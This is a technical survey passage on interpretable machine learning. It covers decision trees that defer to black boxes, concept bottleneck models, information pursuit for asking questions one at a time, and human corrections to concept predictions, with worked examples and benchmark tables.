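*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) lets a tree pass difficult inputs to a black-box model. The method grows an ordinary tree, then decides at each endpoint whether to predict or defer, adding a fixed penalty for every deferred input. Suppose 20 training photographs reach an endpoint and 14 show the same species. Predicting that species makes six errors. If the black box makes three errors on these photographs and the penalty is 0.1 per photograph, the total for deferring is 3 + 20 × 0.1 = 5. This is less than six, so the tree defers.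 With a penalty of 0.2 the total is 7, so the tree predicts the species itself.

On the bird data, a tree with eight levels and yes-or-no concepts classified 57% of the photographs itself and deferred the other 43% to a black box that predicts the species from the pixels. Together, they were as accurate as a bottleneck that used continuous scores and a two-layer network with about 60,000 parameters. The tree alone would be less accurate. For the deferred photographs, the path through the tree explains only why it deferred. This part of the work covers only one dataset.

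Logical rules, such as "yellow belly and hooked bill and not black throat", are even easier to check. De Santis and colleagues found that they worked well with short lists of concepts but had an error of nearly 100% on CUB and CIFAR-10, which had more than 100 concepts each. A rule that joins its conditions with "and" fails if the answer to any one of them is wrong. If each answer is right 97% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all the answers will be right 78% of the time for a rule with eight conditions, but only 3% of the time for a rule with 112.

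### Choosing among several formulas

De Santis and colleagues also let a classifier learn several formulas and choose one for each input. In one version, every formula is a weighted sum, while in the other, a search program builds the formulas from operations the user allows. The second version had to predict a pendulum's horizontal position from concepts such as its angle θ.

| Allowed operations | Average error | Symbols in the formulas |
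|---|---|---|
| +, − | 3.80 | 3 |
| +, −, × | 2.12 | 19 |
| Full set, including sine | 0.46 | 6 |
| Multilayer networks instead of formulas | 0.46 | 706 |

With the full set, the program found the true relation, 8 sin θ + 10. A user who doesn't know trigonometry can ask for a version without it, but its error is larger. The pendulum pictures are synthetic and follow an exact law, which most classification tasks don't. For tasks with many concepts, a mixture of weighted sums gave the better balance.

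The network that selects the formula takes the image itself as input, so two photographs with identical answers can get different labels. The answers alone don't explain the difference, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the network is a black box. Its access to the image may partly explain why extra formulas helped most when concepts were missing.

### Answers that depend on one another

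In a standard bottleneck, every concept feeds directly into the label and no concept affects another, so a symptom, such as the swelling that accompanies arthritis, can look like a cause. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead arranges the concepts in a causal graph and predicts each variable, including the label, as a weighted sum of its direct causes.

A search algorithm proposes the graph from data, and a language model then decides the direction of uncertain links or removes them. On a protein-signalling network with 17 true links, the algorithm made 17 mistakes, and the language model reduced them to seven. Because mistakes can remain, a person should check the graph before reading it as a causal explanation.

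The causal model was 80.5% accurate at detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays, compared with 76.6% for a linear bottleneck and 80.0% for a black box. The graph may not be the only reason for the improvement, because a separate network sets the weights for each input. When the researchers removed concepts from a simulated patient-monitoring task, the causal model still reached 60.5%, compared with 52.7% for the linear bottleneck. The missing information must have come from the input through the weights.

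In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the designer or an algorithm specifies a graph of which concepts may influence which labels. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) uses a causal graph to update related concepts when a person corrects one of them.

For text, *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) answers each question from the text and the answers to earlier questions. If the data follow this graph of dependencies, the extra loss of a standard bottleneck equals the concepts' total correlation, which measures how much the answers still depend on one another once the text is known. If the answers are independent given the text, the graph brings no gain. In the experiments, the method outperformed a standard bottleneck and a black-box network on every benchmark.

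### A table of choices

| Decision | Option | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Independent | Fully annotated data, and users who will correct many answers | The label predictor never sees the concept predictor's mistakes |
| | Sequential | Tasks where the label must not influence the concept scores | Less accurate than joint training on birds |
| | Joint | Tasks where label accuracy matters most | Scores can drift from what the concepts mean |
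| Form of the answers | Logits | The highest accuracy | Hard to read and to correct |
| | Probabilities | Readers who want to see how sure each answer is | Somewhat less accurate on birds |
| | Yes or no | Trees, rules and strict explanations | Discards uncertainty |
| Label predictor | Sparse weighted sum | Most tasks, especially with many concepts | Can't represent combinations |
| | Prototypes | Readers who want a checklist for each class | Every concept counts equally |
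| | Tree that can defer | Tasks where some inputs may go without a concept explanation | One wrong answer can lead down the wrong path |
| | Logical rules | Short lists of reliable concepts | Fail with more than about 100 concepts |
| | Searched formula | Measured quantities that follow a law | The search is slow with many concepts |
| | Causal graph | Fields where experts can check the links | Wrong links give misleading explanations |
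| | Multilayer network | Tasks where the readable options are clearly less accurate | The last step is opaque |

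## Asking questions one at a time

Most label predictors use the answer to every question for every input. Information pursuit chooses questions separately for each input and stops when more answers would hardly change the prediction, so a distinctive bird gets a shorter explanation than a nondescript one. For images, stopping early mainly gives people less to read, because a concept predictor usually computes all its answers at once. When a patient has to answer the questions, it also saves the patient time.

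### The greedy rule

A strategy is a rule that takes the questions and answers so far and returns either the next question or an instruction to stop. Chattopadhyay and colleagues look for the strategy that solves this problem:

minimise E[number of questions]

subject to E[ D_KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | chain) ) ] ≤ ε

The constraint applies the sufficiency condition, with a tolerance ε, to the answers in the chain instead of the answers to the whole question set. A larger ε allows shorter chains that contain less information about the label.

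This problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case of it efficiently. A strategy has to cover every situation that could arise, and with 312 yes-or-no questions, each unasked, answered "yes" or answered "no", there are 3³¹², or about 10¹⁴⁹, situations. Information pursuit settles for a greedy rule that looks only one question ahead:

q₁ = the question with the largest I(q(X); Y)

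qₖ₊₁ = the question with the largest I(q(X); Y | answers to q₁, …, qₖ)

I is the information gain:

I(q(X); Y | history) = H(Y | history) − H(Y | q(X), history)

### An example with four labels

Suppose an image shows A, B, C or D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 bits. There is one question per label, such as "Is it A?", and the answers are always right. The gain is then simply the uncertainty about the answer,

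h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of a "yes".

| Question | Gain at the start | Gain after "not A" | Gain after "not A" and "not B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it A? | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Is it B? | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Is it C? | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Is it D? | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Information pursuit queries A, then B, then C. Half of the images need one question, a quarter need two and a quarter need three, so the average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 1.75 questions. No strategy can do better, because the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the label can't be lower than the label's entropy, which is 1.75 bits here.

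Now suppose that the detector for A gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The gain from the question about A falls to h(0.5) − h(0.1) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, which moves that question from first place to last. Information pursuit now selects only the questions about B, C and D and identifies A by elimination, so the average chain grows to about 2.4 questions.

The greedy order isn't always the shortest. Suppose the classifier may stop once a label reaches a probability of 90%. If it asked the unreliable question about A first, it could stop after a "yes", and it would ask about 1.9 questions on average. The greedy order still needs 2.4, because after "not B" and "not C" the probability of A is only 80%. But its predictions are always right, while those from the shorter chains are right 95% of the time.

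### When to stop

Chattopadhyay and colleagues stop asking questions when the largest remaining gain stays below a threshold for several questions in a row. A single low value isn't enough, because two questions can determine the answer together even if neither is informative alone. In the example that no linear classifier can handle, species A has either a red cap or streaks, but not both, and species B has both or neither. If all four combinations are equally common, asking about the cap gains nothing, but asking about the streaks afterward gains a full bit.

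When the input nearly always determines the label, the classifier uses a simpler rule and stops asking questions once the most likely label reaches a set probability, such as 99%. This rule works badly when the label stays uncertain whatever the answers are, as in many diagnoses, because the classifier may ask every question without reaching that probability.

### How far the greedy rule is from the best strategy

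The greedy rule is guaranteed to need between H(Y) and H(Y) + 1 questions on average if the answers are always right and the question set contains every possible yes-or-no question about the label, including ones like "Is it A or C?". The rule can then always split the remaining probability roughly in half, so it takes only about log₂(1/p) questions to identify a label with probability p. For 200 equally common species, the average would lie between 7.64 and 8.64 questions.

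Real question sets contain far fewer questions than this. CUB has 312 attributes, while there are 2²⁰⁰ ways to divide its 200 species into two groups. With an arbitrary question set, the greedy rule can do badly. *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization* (Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1985 proof that, for some problems with n labels, the greedy rule needs at least n/16 times as many questions as the best strategy. With 200 labels, that is at least 12.5 times as many.

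They explain the rule's good record in practice by the fact that real question sets usually contain a fairly even split. Suppose that at every step some question has a probability of "yes" within δ of one half. If the answers are always right, the greedy rule then needs at most

H(Y) / h(½ + δ)

questions on average. Even with δ = 0.4, where the best available question may split the probability 90 to 10, this is only about twice the entropy. They tested the bound on the class-level labels for birds and on a similar dataset of 50 animals with 85 attributes.

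| | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the label | 7.64 | 5.64 |
| Questions asked, on average | 7.70 | 5.73 |
| Largest δ at any step | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Upper bound from δ | 8.93 | 6.17 |

The greedy rule was therefore within 2% of the lowest possible average on both datasets. But a builder can't know δ before running the rule, and the answers here came from the labels, so none were wrong.

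If each answer is wrong with probability α, independently of the label and of the other answers, the bound becomes

H(Y) / (h(½ + δ) − h(α))

With splits as even as in the bird data, an error rate of 3% raises the bound from 8.9 to 11.6 questions, and a rate of 10% raises it to 19.8.

The assumption of independent errors matters a great deal. In 2010, Golovin, Krause and Ray showed that greedy halving, which is close to optimal when the answers are right, can perform very poorly when they are noisy. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) reports that greedily reducing uncertainty often performs poorly when the tests are also correlated, and proposes choosing tests by a different score that accounts for the dependencies. Concept predictors are likely to make correlated errors. In a badly lit photograph, for example, the answers about the colours of the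 belly, breast and throat may all be wrong.

### The generative version

To compute information gain, a classifier has to estimate how likely each answer is for each label, given the answers so far. A decision tree does this by counting the training examples with the same answers. But if each question halves the number of matching bird photographs, only about one is left to count after 12 questions.

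Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid this by training a variational autoencoder on the answers and labels. This is a pair of networks in which an encoder summarises the data in a short list of hidden numbers, z, and a decoder predicts the data from z. Their model assumes that

p(answers, z, y) = p(y) p(z) ∏ p(answer to q | z, y)

where the product runs over all the questions. The hidden numbers allow the answers to be related even when the label is known. In a species whose males have both a red cap and a red breast, and whose females have neither, z can represent the sex. Earlier implementations, including the bird identifier by Branson and colleagues, assumed that the answers were independent once the species was known.

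Choosing each question takes four steps:

1. For every possible label, draw values of z that fit the answers so far.
2. Use the decoder to predict the answer to each question from each value of z, and average the predictions.
3. Compute every question's information gain and ask the one with the largest.
4. Update the probability of each label in proportion to how well it predicted the answer.

Step 1 uses a method called the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which repeatedly changes z as follows:

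zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + η∇U(zᵢ) + √(2η) ζᵢ₊₁

U(z) is the logarithm of how well z explains the answers, up to a constant, and η is a small step size. The middle term moves z towards better explanations, and the random noise ζ lets it reach others. For the birds, the method drew 12,000 values at each step.

In the chain for the Great Crested Flycatcher, the uncertainty starts at 7.64 bits, given 200 equally common species. The first five answers left four likely species, or at most about 2 bits. They removed over 5 bits, although five yes-or-no questions can't remove more than 5 on average. An uncommon answer removes more than the average, and a yellow belly probably rules out most of the remaining species. Four more questions raised the probability of the flycatcher to 99%.

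Bird photographs needed an average of 14.7 questions, almost twice the 7.70 needed with perfect answers. Much of the difference probably comes from errors in the concept predictor. The autoencoder learned from the predictor's answers, including its mistakes, so one answer that doesn't fit a species makes that species less likely but doesn't rule it out.

With the same questions, information pursuit was more accurate than a standard decision tree on all five datasets. For example, its accuracy was 76.7% versus the tree's 68.8% on birds, 71.2% versus 63.0% on news topics, and 91.0% versus 78.0% on handwritten Japanese characters.

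### Training a network to choose the questions

The generative version is slow. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it took about 47 seconds to choose each question, and running it once on the test images took weeks. Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, cut this to 0.11 seconds by training a network to choose the question directly. The questioner g takes a history S, meaning a set of questions and their answers, and picks the next question. The classifier f then predicts the label from the history and the new answer. Training looks for the f and g that

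minimise E[ D_KL( P(Y | X) ‖ f(S ∪ {q, q(X)}) ) ], where q = g(S)

For a given history of questions and answers, the classifier can come closest to the true label probabilities when the new answer is as informative as possible. The best possible questioner therefore picks the question with the largest information gain, as information pursuit does, but without calculating the gain. Real networks only approximate this ideal questioner.

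Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a training image and a random number k, anywhere from zero to the size of the question set.
2. Build a history by answering k randomly chosen questions about the image. For birds, this is a list of 312 numbers, with 1 for "yes", −1 for "no" and 0 for questions not yet asked.
3. Let the questioner score every question, and add the answer to the one with the highest score.
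4. Let the classifier predict the label, and adjust both networks to reduce its error.

Picking the highest-scoring question is a discrete choice, like snapping a vector to a written concept, so step 4 calculates the update as if the questioner had chosen smoothly among all the questions.

Random histories also differ from those that occur in use, where each question follows from the last. So after a first phase with random histories, training switches to histories that the current questioner generates. On most datasets, this improved accuracy for the same number of questions. Skipping the random phase often gave slightly better results, but took much more computation.

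The classifier can stop asking questions when a label reaches a set probability or after a fixed number of questions. If the label stays uncertain, the classifier stops when several questions in a row have hardly reduced the label's entropy.

Another way to train a questioner is reinforcement learning, which tries out sequences of questions and makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Using the same network designs, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared two such methods, one rewarded only for the final prediction and the other for the prediction after every question. The table shows the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of questions, which is larger when a method reaches good accuracy with fewer questions.

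| | Random questions | Reward at the end | Reward at every step | Generative | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.557 | 0.662 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.716 |
| News topics | 0.423 | 0.389 | 0.431 | 0.691 | 0.680 |
| Digits | 0.868 | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.964 | 0.956 |
| Japanese characters | 0.775 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.872 | 0.911 |
| Clothing | 0.735 | 0.770 | 0.804 | 0.831 | 0.849 |

Reinforcement learning did worse than both forms of information pursuit on every dataset. On the news dataset, with 1,000 questions to choose from, it was hardly better than asking at random. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspect that a reward given only after a long series of questions provides too little information about which ones were useful. The variational method trains on one step at a time, so it gets a signal after every question.

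They also tested the method on diagnosis from symptoms, stopping after 20 questions. The three SymCAT datasets cover 200, 300 and 400 diseases and contain artificial patients generated from a symptom-checking website. MuZhi and Dxy contain real cases from Chinese health websites.

| Accuracy after 20 questions | Variational | Generative (BSODA) | Reinforcement learning (REFUEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
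| SymCAT-200 | 0.681 | 0.556 | 0.548 |
| SymCAT-300 | 0.599 | 0.475 | 0.482 |
| SymCAT-400 | 0.513 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| MuZhi | 0.706 | 0.726 | 0.718 |
| Dxy | 0.806 | 0.811 | 0.757 |

The variational method was much better than the generative one on simulated patients, but slightly worse on the real cases in MuZhi and Dxy. These two datasets have only about 500 training cases each, and a generative model can learn from fewer examples if its assumptions are roughly right. The difference on Dxy is well within the variation between training runs.

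### When one answer is doubtful

The variational method learns how reliable each question is on average, such as the 10% error rate of the detector for A. It doesn't account for an answer that may be doubtful for a particular image. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of bowel cancer, where abnormal lymph nodes are strong evidence. If a scan doesn't show the lymph nodes, the concept predictor still answers yes or no, and the classifier uses that answer like any other.

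To measure the doubt, they run the concept predictor several times with random parts of the network switched off, which gives several probabilities p for the same answer. The uncertainty is

mean of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first term is meant to capture ambiguity in the image, and the second the model's own lack of knowledge. If three runs give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the terms are 0.19 and 0.06, for a total of 0.25. But the two terms always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average of the runs. Three runs of 0.5 therefore also give 0.25, so the total can't be used to tell the two kinds of doubt apart. On the skin-lesion dataset Derm7pt, the total still identified wrong answers better than the entropy of the predicted answer did, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.75, probably because it averages over several runs.

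Nahiduzzaman and colleagues use the uncertainty in two ways. One version withholds doubtful answers from the classifier. The other, which worked better, gives the questioner the uncertainty of every answer and penalises it during training for choosing questions that the concept predictor got wrong. This version stops asking questions only when the classifier is confident and its confidence has barely changed over the last few questions. Across five medical datasets, it was about 5% more accurate than the original and asked about 20% fewer questions.

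For one breast ultrasound, the original method asked two questions whose answers were uncertain, got both answers wrong and classified a malignant tumour as benign. The new version started with questions whose answers were more certain and correctly classified the tumour as malignant after five questions.

The results show less clearly how much each part of the method contributes. On Derm7pt, which has 38 concepts, the version with neither the penalty nor the new stopping rule was 82.2% accurate with 27.1 questions. The stopping rule alone raised accuracy to 84.7%, the penalty alone lowered it to 81.3%, and the two together gave 90.4% with 23.5 questions. Accuracy varied by 2 to 4 percentage points between runs, so the small differences mean little. The penalty also requires correct concept labels for training. On knee X-rays, where the concept predictor was weak, the predictor's uncertainty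 was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong.

### Letting a language model ask

A language model can both choose the questions and predict the label without any training for the task. But information gain depends on the probabilities of the labels, and a language model's probabilities are often far too confident or not confident enough. Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, found that the entropy computed from a model's own probabilities stayed almost flat as the answers accumulated in a game of 20 Questions, which makes it little help in choosing the next question.

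They replace it with the size of a prediction set, which contains every label whose probability is above a threshold. If a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, "wolf" 0.3, "fox" 0.15 and "cat" 0.05, a threshold of 0.1 leaves three labels in the set. This technique, called conformal prediction, uses separate labelled examples to choose a threshold so that the set contains the true label at least, say, 90% of the time. It works even if the probabilities are badly off, although the sets may then be large.

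A small set implies low entropy, because

H(Y | answers) < λ + (1 − α′) log₂ E[size of the set]

where α is the allowed share of misses, α′ is slightly smaller than α, and λ depends mainly on α and the number of labels. At each step, the method picks the question that it expects to leave the smallest set. For 20 labels and α = 0.1, λ is about 1 bit, so the bound stays at about 1 bit even when every set contains a single label. It is useful for ranking questions but not for measuring the entropy itself.

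Setting a separate threshold for every possible chain would require far too many examples, so Chan and colleagues use one threshold for each chain length. The 90% therefore holds on average over randomly generated chains of that length, not for the particular chain a user sees.

In a game of 20 Questions between two copies of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, one copy tried to guess which of 20 animals was the other's secret answer.

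| Method | Answers | Accuracy | Questions, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information pursuit, model's own probabilities | Yes or no | 31% | 11.4 |
| Conformal information pursuit | Yes or no | 37% | 11.9 |
| Uncertainty of Thought | Yes or no | 57% | 13.6 |
| Information pursuit, model's own probabilities | Free text | 65% | 10.0 |
| Conformal information pursuit | Free text | 83% | 10.6 |

The conformal version did best with free-text answers, which can carry much more than one bit of information. With yes-or-no answers, it lost to Uncertainty of Thought, a method that simulates several questions ahead before choosing one, so looking only one step ahead may hurt performance here. All the yes-or-no results are poor, since about 4.3 well-chosen questions are enough to identify one of 20 animals if the player interprets the answers correctly. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and the much stronger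 models of 2026 may estimate their own uncertainty better.

Chan and colleagues also used MediQ, which turns questions from US medical licensing exams into an interview. One language model plays the patient, and another plays the doctor, who chooses among four possible answers. The conformal version of information pursuit was more accurate than the ordinary version in internal medicine and paediatrics, and about equal in neurology. Neurology had only 36 cases for setting the thresholds, and its prediction sets contained the right answer less often than intended. The interviews were easier than real ones because the researchers made the list of questions from the facts in each patient's record, so the doctor could ask only questions that the record answered.

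### How readable the chains are

The length of a chain depends on the task and on how much each question covers. The table gives average lengths for image and text tasks. The two versions used different stopping rules for birds and news, so those rows are only roughly comparable.

| Task | Available questions | Generative | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, by patches | 676 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Japanese characters, by patches | 676 | 12.9 | 20.3 |
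| Clothing, by patches | 676 | 14.5 | 19.4 |
| Birds, by attributes | 312 | 14.7 | 18.8 |
| News topics, by words | 1,000 | 199.3 | 195.9 |

Questions that each cover more of the input make the chain shorter, but not necessarily simpler. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues used questions about single pixels of a digit, the generative version needed 21.1 questions. With 4 × 4-pixel patches, it needed only 4.6, but these revealed 54.7 pixels in total. They chose 3 × 3 patches as a compromise, because a single pixel means little to a person and a large patch contains too many details at once.

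The news chains are long because nearly every answer is "no". A headline and its short description contain on average 8.6 of the 1,000 words, so a question about a typical word has less than a 1% chance of a "yes" and provides at most about 0.07 bits of information. Ten equally common topics have an entropy of 3.3 bits, so identifying the topic would take at least 46 such questions. In one example, the classifier asked 125 questions. The first "yes", to the word "eat", pointed to food or wellness. The words "visit", "york" and "bar" and the word stem "citi" then moved the prediction to travel.

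A list of 125 answers is tedious to read, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues displayed only the 20 that changed the probabilities most. The shorter list is much easier to follow, but it leaves out 105 answers that also contributed to the prediction. Better questions would help more than a better way of choosing them. A few questions about a headline's subject could replace dozens about single words, if they can be answered reliably.

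Even a short chain doesn't show the rule that connects the answers to the label. Chattopadhyay and colleagues criticised CBMs for using a black box in this step, but the variational classifier and the language model are both neural networks too. A reader can see how the probabilities changed after each answer but not how the network calculated them. A small decision tree is less accurate, but an expert can check every branch before anyone relies on it. Information pursuit produces a branch only when an input arrives, so an expert can check individual chains but not the whole set.

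## Correcting an answer to change the prediction

A person who disagrees with one of the classifier's answers can overwrite it and see what the label becomes. Only the label predictor runs again, using the edited answers, so in a standard bottleneck every other answer stays the same.

If the label predictor receives probabilities or yes-or-no answers, the person's "yes" becomes 1 and "no" becomes 0. Logits need an extra step because no particular logit means "yes". Koh and colleagues take the logits that the concept predictor gave a concept on the training images, and use the 95th percentile for "yes" and the 5th for "no". If those percentiles are 2 and −5 for "black throat", a birdwatcher's "no" becomes −5, which is clearly low but still common in the training data.

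On CUB, one correction usually changes several scores. The 112 attributes include a separate yes-or-no question for each wing colour, and someone who sees that the wing is black also knows that it isn't red. Koh and colleagues therefore correct all the wing colours together and count this as one query.

Since a correction changes only the model, it can't show what causes the label. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) warn against confusing these corrections with interventions in causal models. They consider a correction closer to requesting more information about an input, as a doctor does by ordering a test.

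### Simulated corrections

Koh and colleagues tested corrections without experts by copying the right answers from the datasets. For knee X-rays, they corrected the findings in a fixed order chosen on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The independent bottleneck gained the most from corrections. It was slightly worse than the others without them but better once all ten findings were correct, because its label predictor had been trained on correct answers. A joint model with λ = 0.01, which gave the concept loss very little weight, got slightly worse with corrections. Its scores no longer represented the findings accurately, so its label predictor used the true values incorrectly.

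Corrections also raised accuracy substantially on birds, but only after several groups of attributes had been corrected. Koh and colleagues chose the groups at random, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. Corrections helped the joint model more when it used probabilities instead of logits, which suggests that the percentile rule is part of the reason for the smaller gains with logits.

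These simulations assume an expert who never makes a mistake. On CUB, the "right" answer is the majority answer for the species, so it may be wrong for an unusual individual. It also gives the classifier a clue to the species that the photograph may not contain. Koh and colleagues limited this by correcting only answers about parts that the dataset records as visible. For knees, most of the corrections come from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues take the results as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. Only a study with radiologists could establish this.

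### Choosing which answer to check

Few people will check 112 answers for every photograph, so the classifier needs a policy, a rule for choosing which answer to check next. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each unchecked concept a score:

score = α × uncertainty + β × expected effect − γ × cost

The uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted answer. The expected effect is the difference between the predicted label's current probability and its average probability after the check, where the average weights each possible answer by its probability. The builder tunes α, β and γ on validation data.

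The table applies the first two parts to the invented bird classifier from the start, which gave the species a probability of 0.343.

| Concept | Concept score | Uncertainty (bits) | Species probability if "yes" | If "no" | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.389 | 0.079 | 0.015 |
| Hooked bill | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.668 | 0.310 | 0.003 |
| Black throat | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.259 | 0.721 | 0.009 |

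The answer about the throat is the most uncertain, and a "no" would reverse the prediction. Its expected effect is still smaller than the belly's, because the likely small fall and the unlikely large rise nearly cancel out. This may be one reason the two parts worked better together than alone.

Cost matters when some answers need a specialist. Chauhan and colleagues consulted experts and assigned costs of 1, 3 and 10 to chest X-ray findings that are easy, moderately difficult and very difficult to label. Taking these costs into account gave better predictions for the same total cost.

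According to the paper's results section, the policy beat every fixed order by 20% to 25% with five corrections, although the abstract gives a gain of 5% to 10% over competing methods. An oracle that used the true label to pick each correction did considerably better than the policy.

A real user may not achieve the full gain on birds. The model's least confident answers are often about features that people can't see either. For one photograph, the policy selected questions about the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. The simulated expert could answer because the labels describe the species, but a person working from the photograph might not be able to.

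### Training a model to receive corrections

A standard bottleneck never encounters a correction during training. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues include them, using a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by two vectors computed from the image. One stands for "present" and the other for "absent", and the label predictor receives the mixture

p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector)

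where p is the probability of the concept. A correction sets p to 1 or 0. Because the vectors can hold more than the answer, these models stay accurate when the question set is incomplete.

For each training image, the method corrects a random subset of the concepts, a quarter of them on average, and then makes a few more corrections one at a time. A network learns to choose these extra corrections by imitating an oracle that picks whichever one most raises the probability of the true label. Training penalises a wrong label both before and after the extra corrections, and the later penalty grows by a factor of 1.1 with each one, reaching 1.77 times the earlier penalty after six.

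On CUB and a dataset of celebrity faces, randomly correcting about a quarter of the concepts raised accuracy by roughly 10%. The learned policy chose corrections at least as well as Chauhan and colleagues' policy and was up to twice as fast. Before any corrections, the model's accuracy on CUB was 78.0%, compared with 79.0% for the ordinary concept embedding model. Putting more weight on quick gains from corrections lowered this accuracy to 76.2% and made the concept answers less accurate. The model is also more susceptible to malicious corrections.

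### Updating related answers

If a birdwatcher says that a warbler is mainly yellow, its crown is probably yellow too. A standard bottleneck leaves the crown's score unchanged, so the user has to correct it separately. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead predict a joint normal distribution over all the logits, with a mean μ for each concept and a covariance for each pair. When the user sets concept 1 to the logit η₁, the mean of concept 2 becomes

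μ₂ + (Σ₂₁ / Σ₁₁)(η₁ − μ₁)

where Σ₂₁ is the covariance of the two concepts and Σ₁₁ is the variance of the first. Suppose "mainly yellow" has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, "yellow crown" has a mean of −0.5, and their covariance is 0.8. Correcting the first to a logit of 2 raises the crown's mean to −0.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 1.9, which changes the probability at the mean from 0.38 to 0.87.

The percentile rule can move a logit in the wrong direction. If the model already gives "mainly yellow" a logit of 4 and the 95th percentile is 3, confirming the answer lowers the logit by 1, which also lowers the predicted probability of a yellow crown. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore always move the logit towards the person's answer but keep it within a range that is plausible under the model.

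On birds and on CIFAR-10, the first few corrections helped the model more than they helped the alternatives, and checking the most uncertain answers first worked much better than checking at random. Before any corrections, the model's accuracy on birds was 69.9%, compared with 67.7% for a similar bottleneck without the covariances. An earlier method, which predicts each concept from the previous ones, did as well only when nearly all the concepts were correct, and it took about 15 times as long to run. The updates depend on the person answering correctly, since a mistaken correction also shifts the related concepts.

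### When a correct answer makes the prediction worse

Two wrong answers can cancel each other out. Suppose the invented classifier is given an image of a bird of its species that has a yellow belly, a straight bill and no black throat. It outputs 0.9 for a yellow belly, 0.9 for a hooked bill and 0.6 for a black throat, so its last two answers are wrong.

| Corrections so far | Score | Probability of the species |
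|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Hooked bill set to 0 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| Black throat also set to 0 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

A user who stops after the first correction has replaced a right prediction with a wrong one.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, measured how often a partial set of corrections is harmful, meaning that it raises the average loss on the label compared with making no corrections. They study hybrid bottlenecks, whose label predictor receives some unnamed numbers from the image as well as the concept scores. These numbers make up for missing concepts, but they stay fixed when a person corrects a concept, so the predictor can receive combinations of numbers and scores that never occurred in training.

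Earlier work proposed two conditions for keeping such extra information harmless. The unnamed numbers must hold everything about the label that the concepts miss, and each concept's own information must stay in its own score. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a model's concepts can still raise the loss by any amount, even when the model satisfies the second condition exactly and comes as close as desired to the first.

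The experiment on CUB used 80 sets of 50 concepts, drawn from the 312 image-level attributes, and compared three models on each set. The first was not trained for corrections. Training for the second also minimised the loss with all 50 concepts correct, and training for the third added a penalty whenever one more correction raised the loss. The concepts were then corrected in 512 random orders.

| | All-correct loss only | With the added penalty |
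|---|---|---|
| Orders with a harmful stage | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest rise in loss at any stage, on average | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Accuracy before corrections | 78.21% | 78.11% |

Training for the all-correct case made full correction safe on average: it had raised the loss by 0.0198, and now lowered it by 0.0019. But most orders of correction still had a harmful stage along the way. The added penalty removed most of the harm and barely reduced accuracy. Harm was more common when the 50 concepts explained less of the label.

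The 91.2% sounds worse than it is because it counts even tiny rises in the average loss, and the typical worst rise was only 0.0054. But the average can fall while many individual predictions get worse. The answers were also corrected in random orders, whereas a real user would probably start with the ones that look wrong.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) extend the joint normal distribution to the unnamed numbers, so correcting a concept also updates those numbers instead of leaving them fixed. They report that their model is more accurate than competing models when concepts are missing, and that corrections still work.

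### Noisy and unfamiliar images

Corrections should be most useful when the image is poor, for example when an X-ray is noisy but a radiologist can still read it. If a person corrects every concept in a standard bottleneck, the label predictor receives the same numbers whether the image is clean or noisy. In a concept embedding model, however, the corrected vectors are still computed from the noisy image. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici et al., 2025) found that such models remained much less accurate on noisy images even after every concept was corrected.

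Their repair, MixCEM, splits each vector into a part that is the same for every image and a part that depends on the image:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × image-dependent part

H(p) is the entropy of the predicted answer. At p = 0.5 the entropy is 1 bit, so the image-dependent part disappears, while at p = 0.9 about half of that part remains. This works because predicted answers tend to be more uncertain on noisy images.

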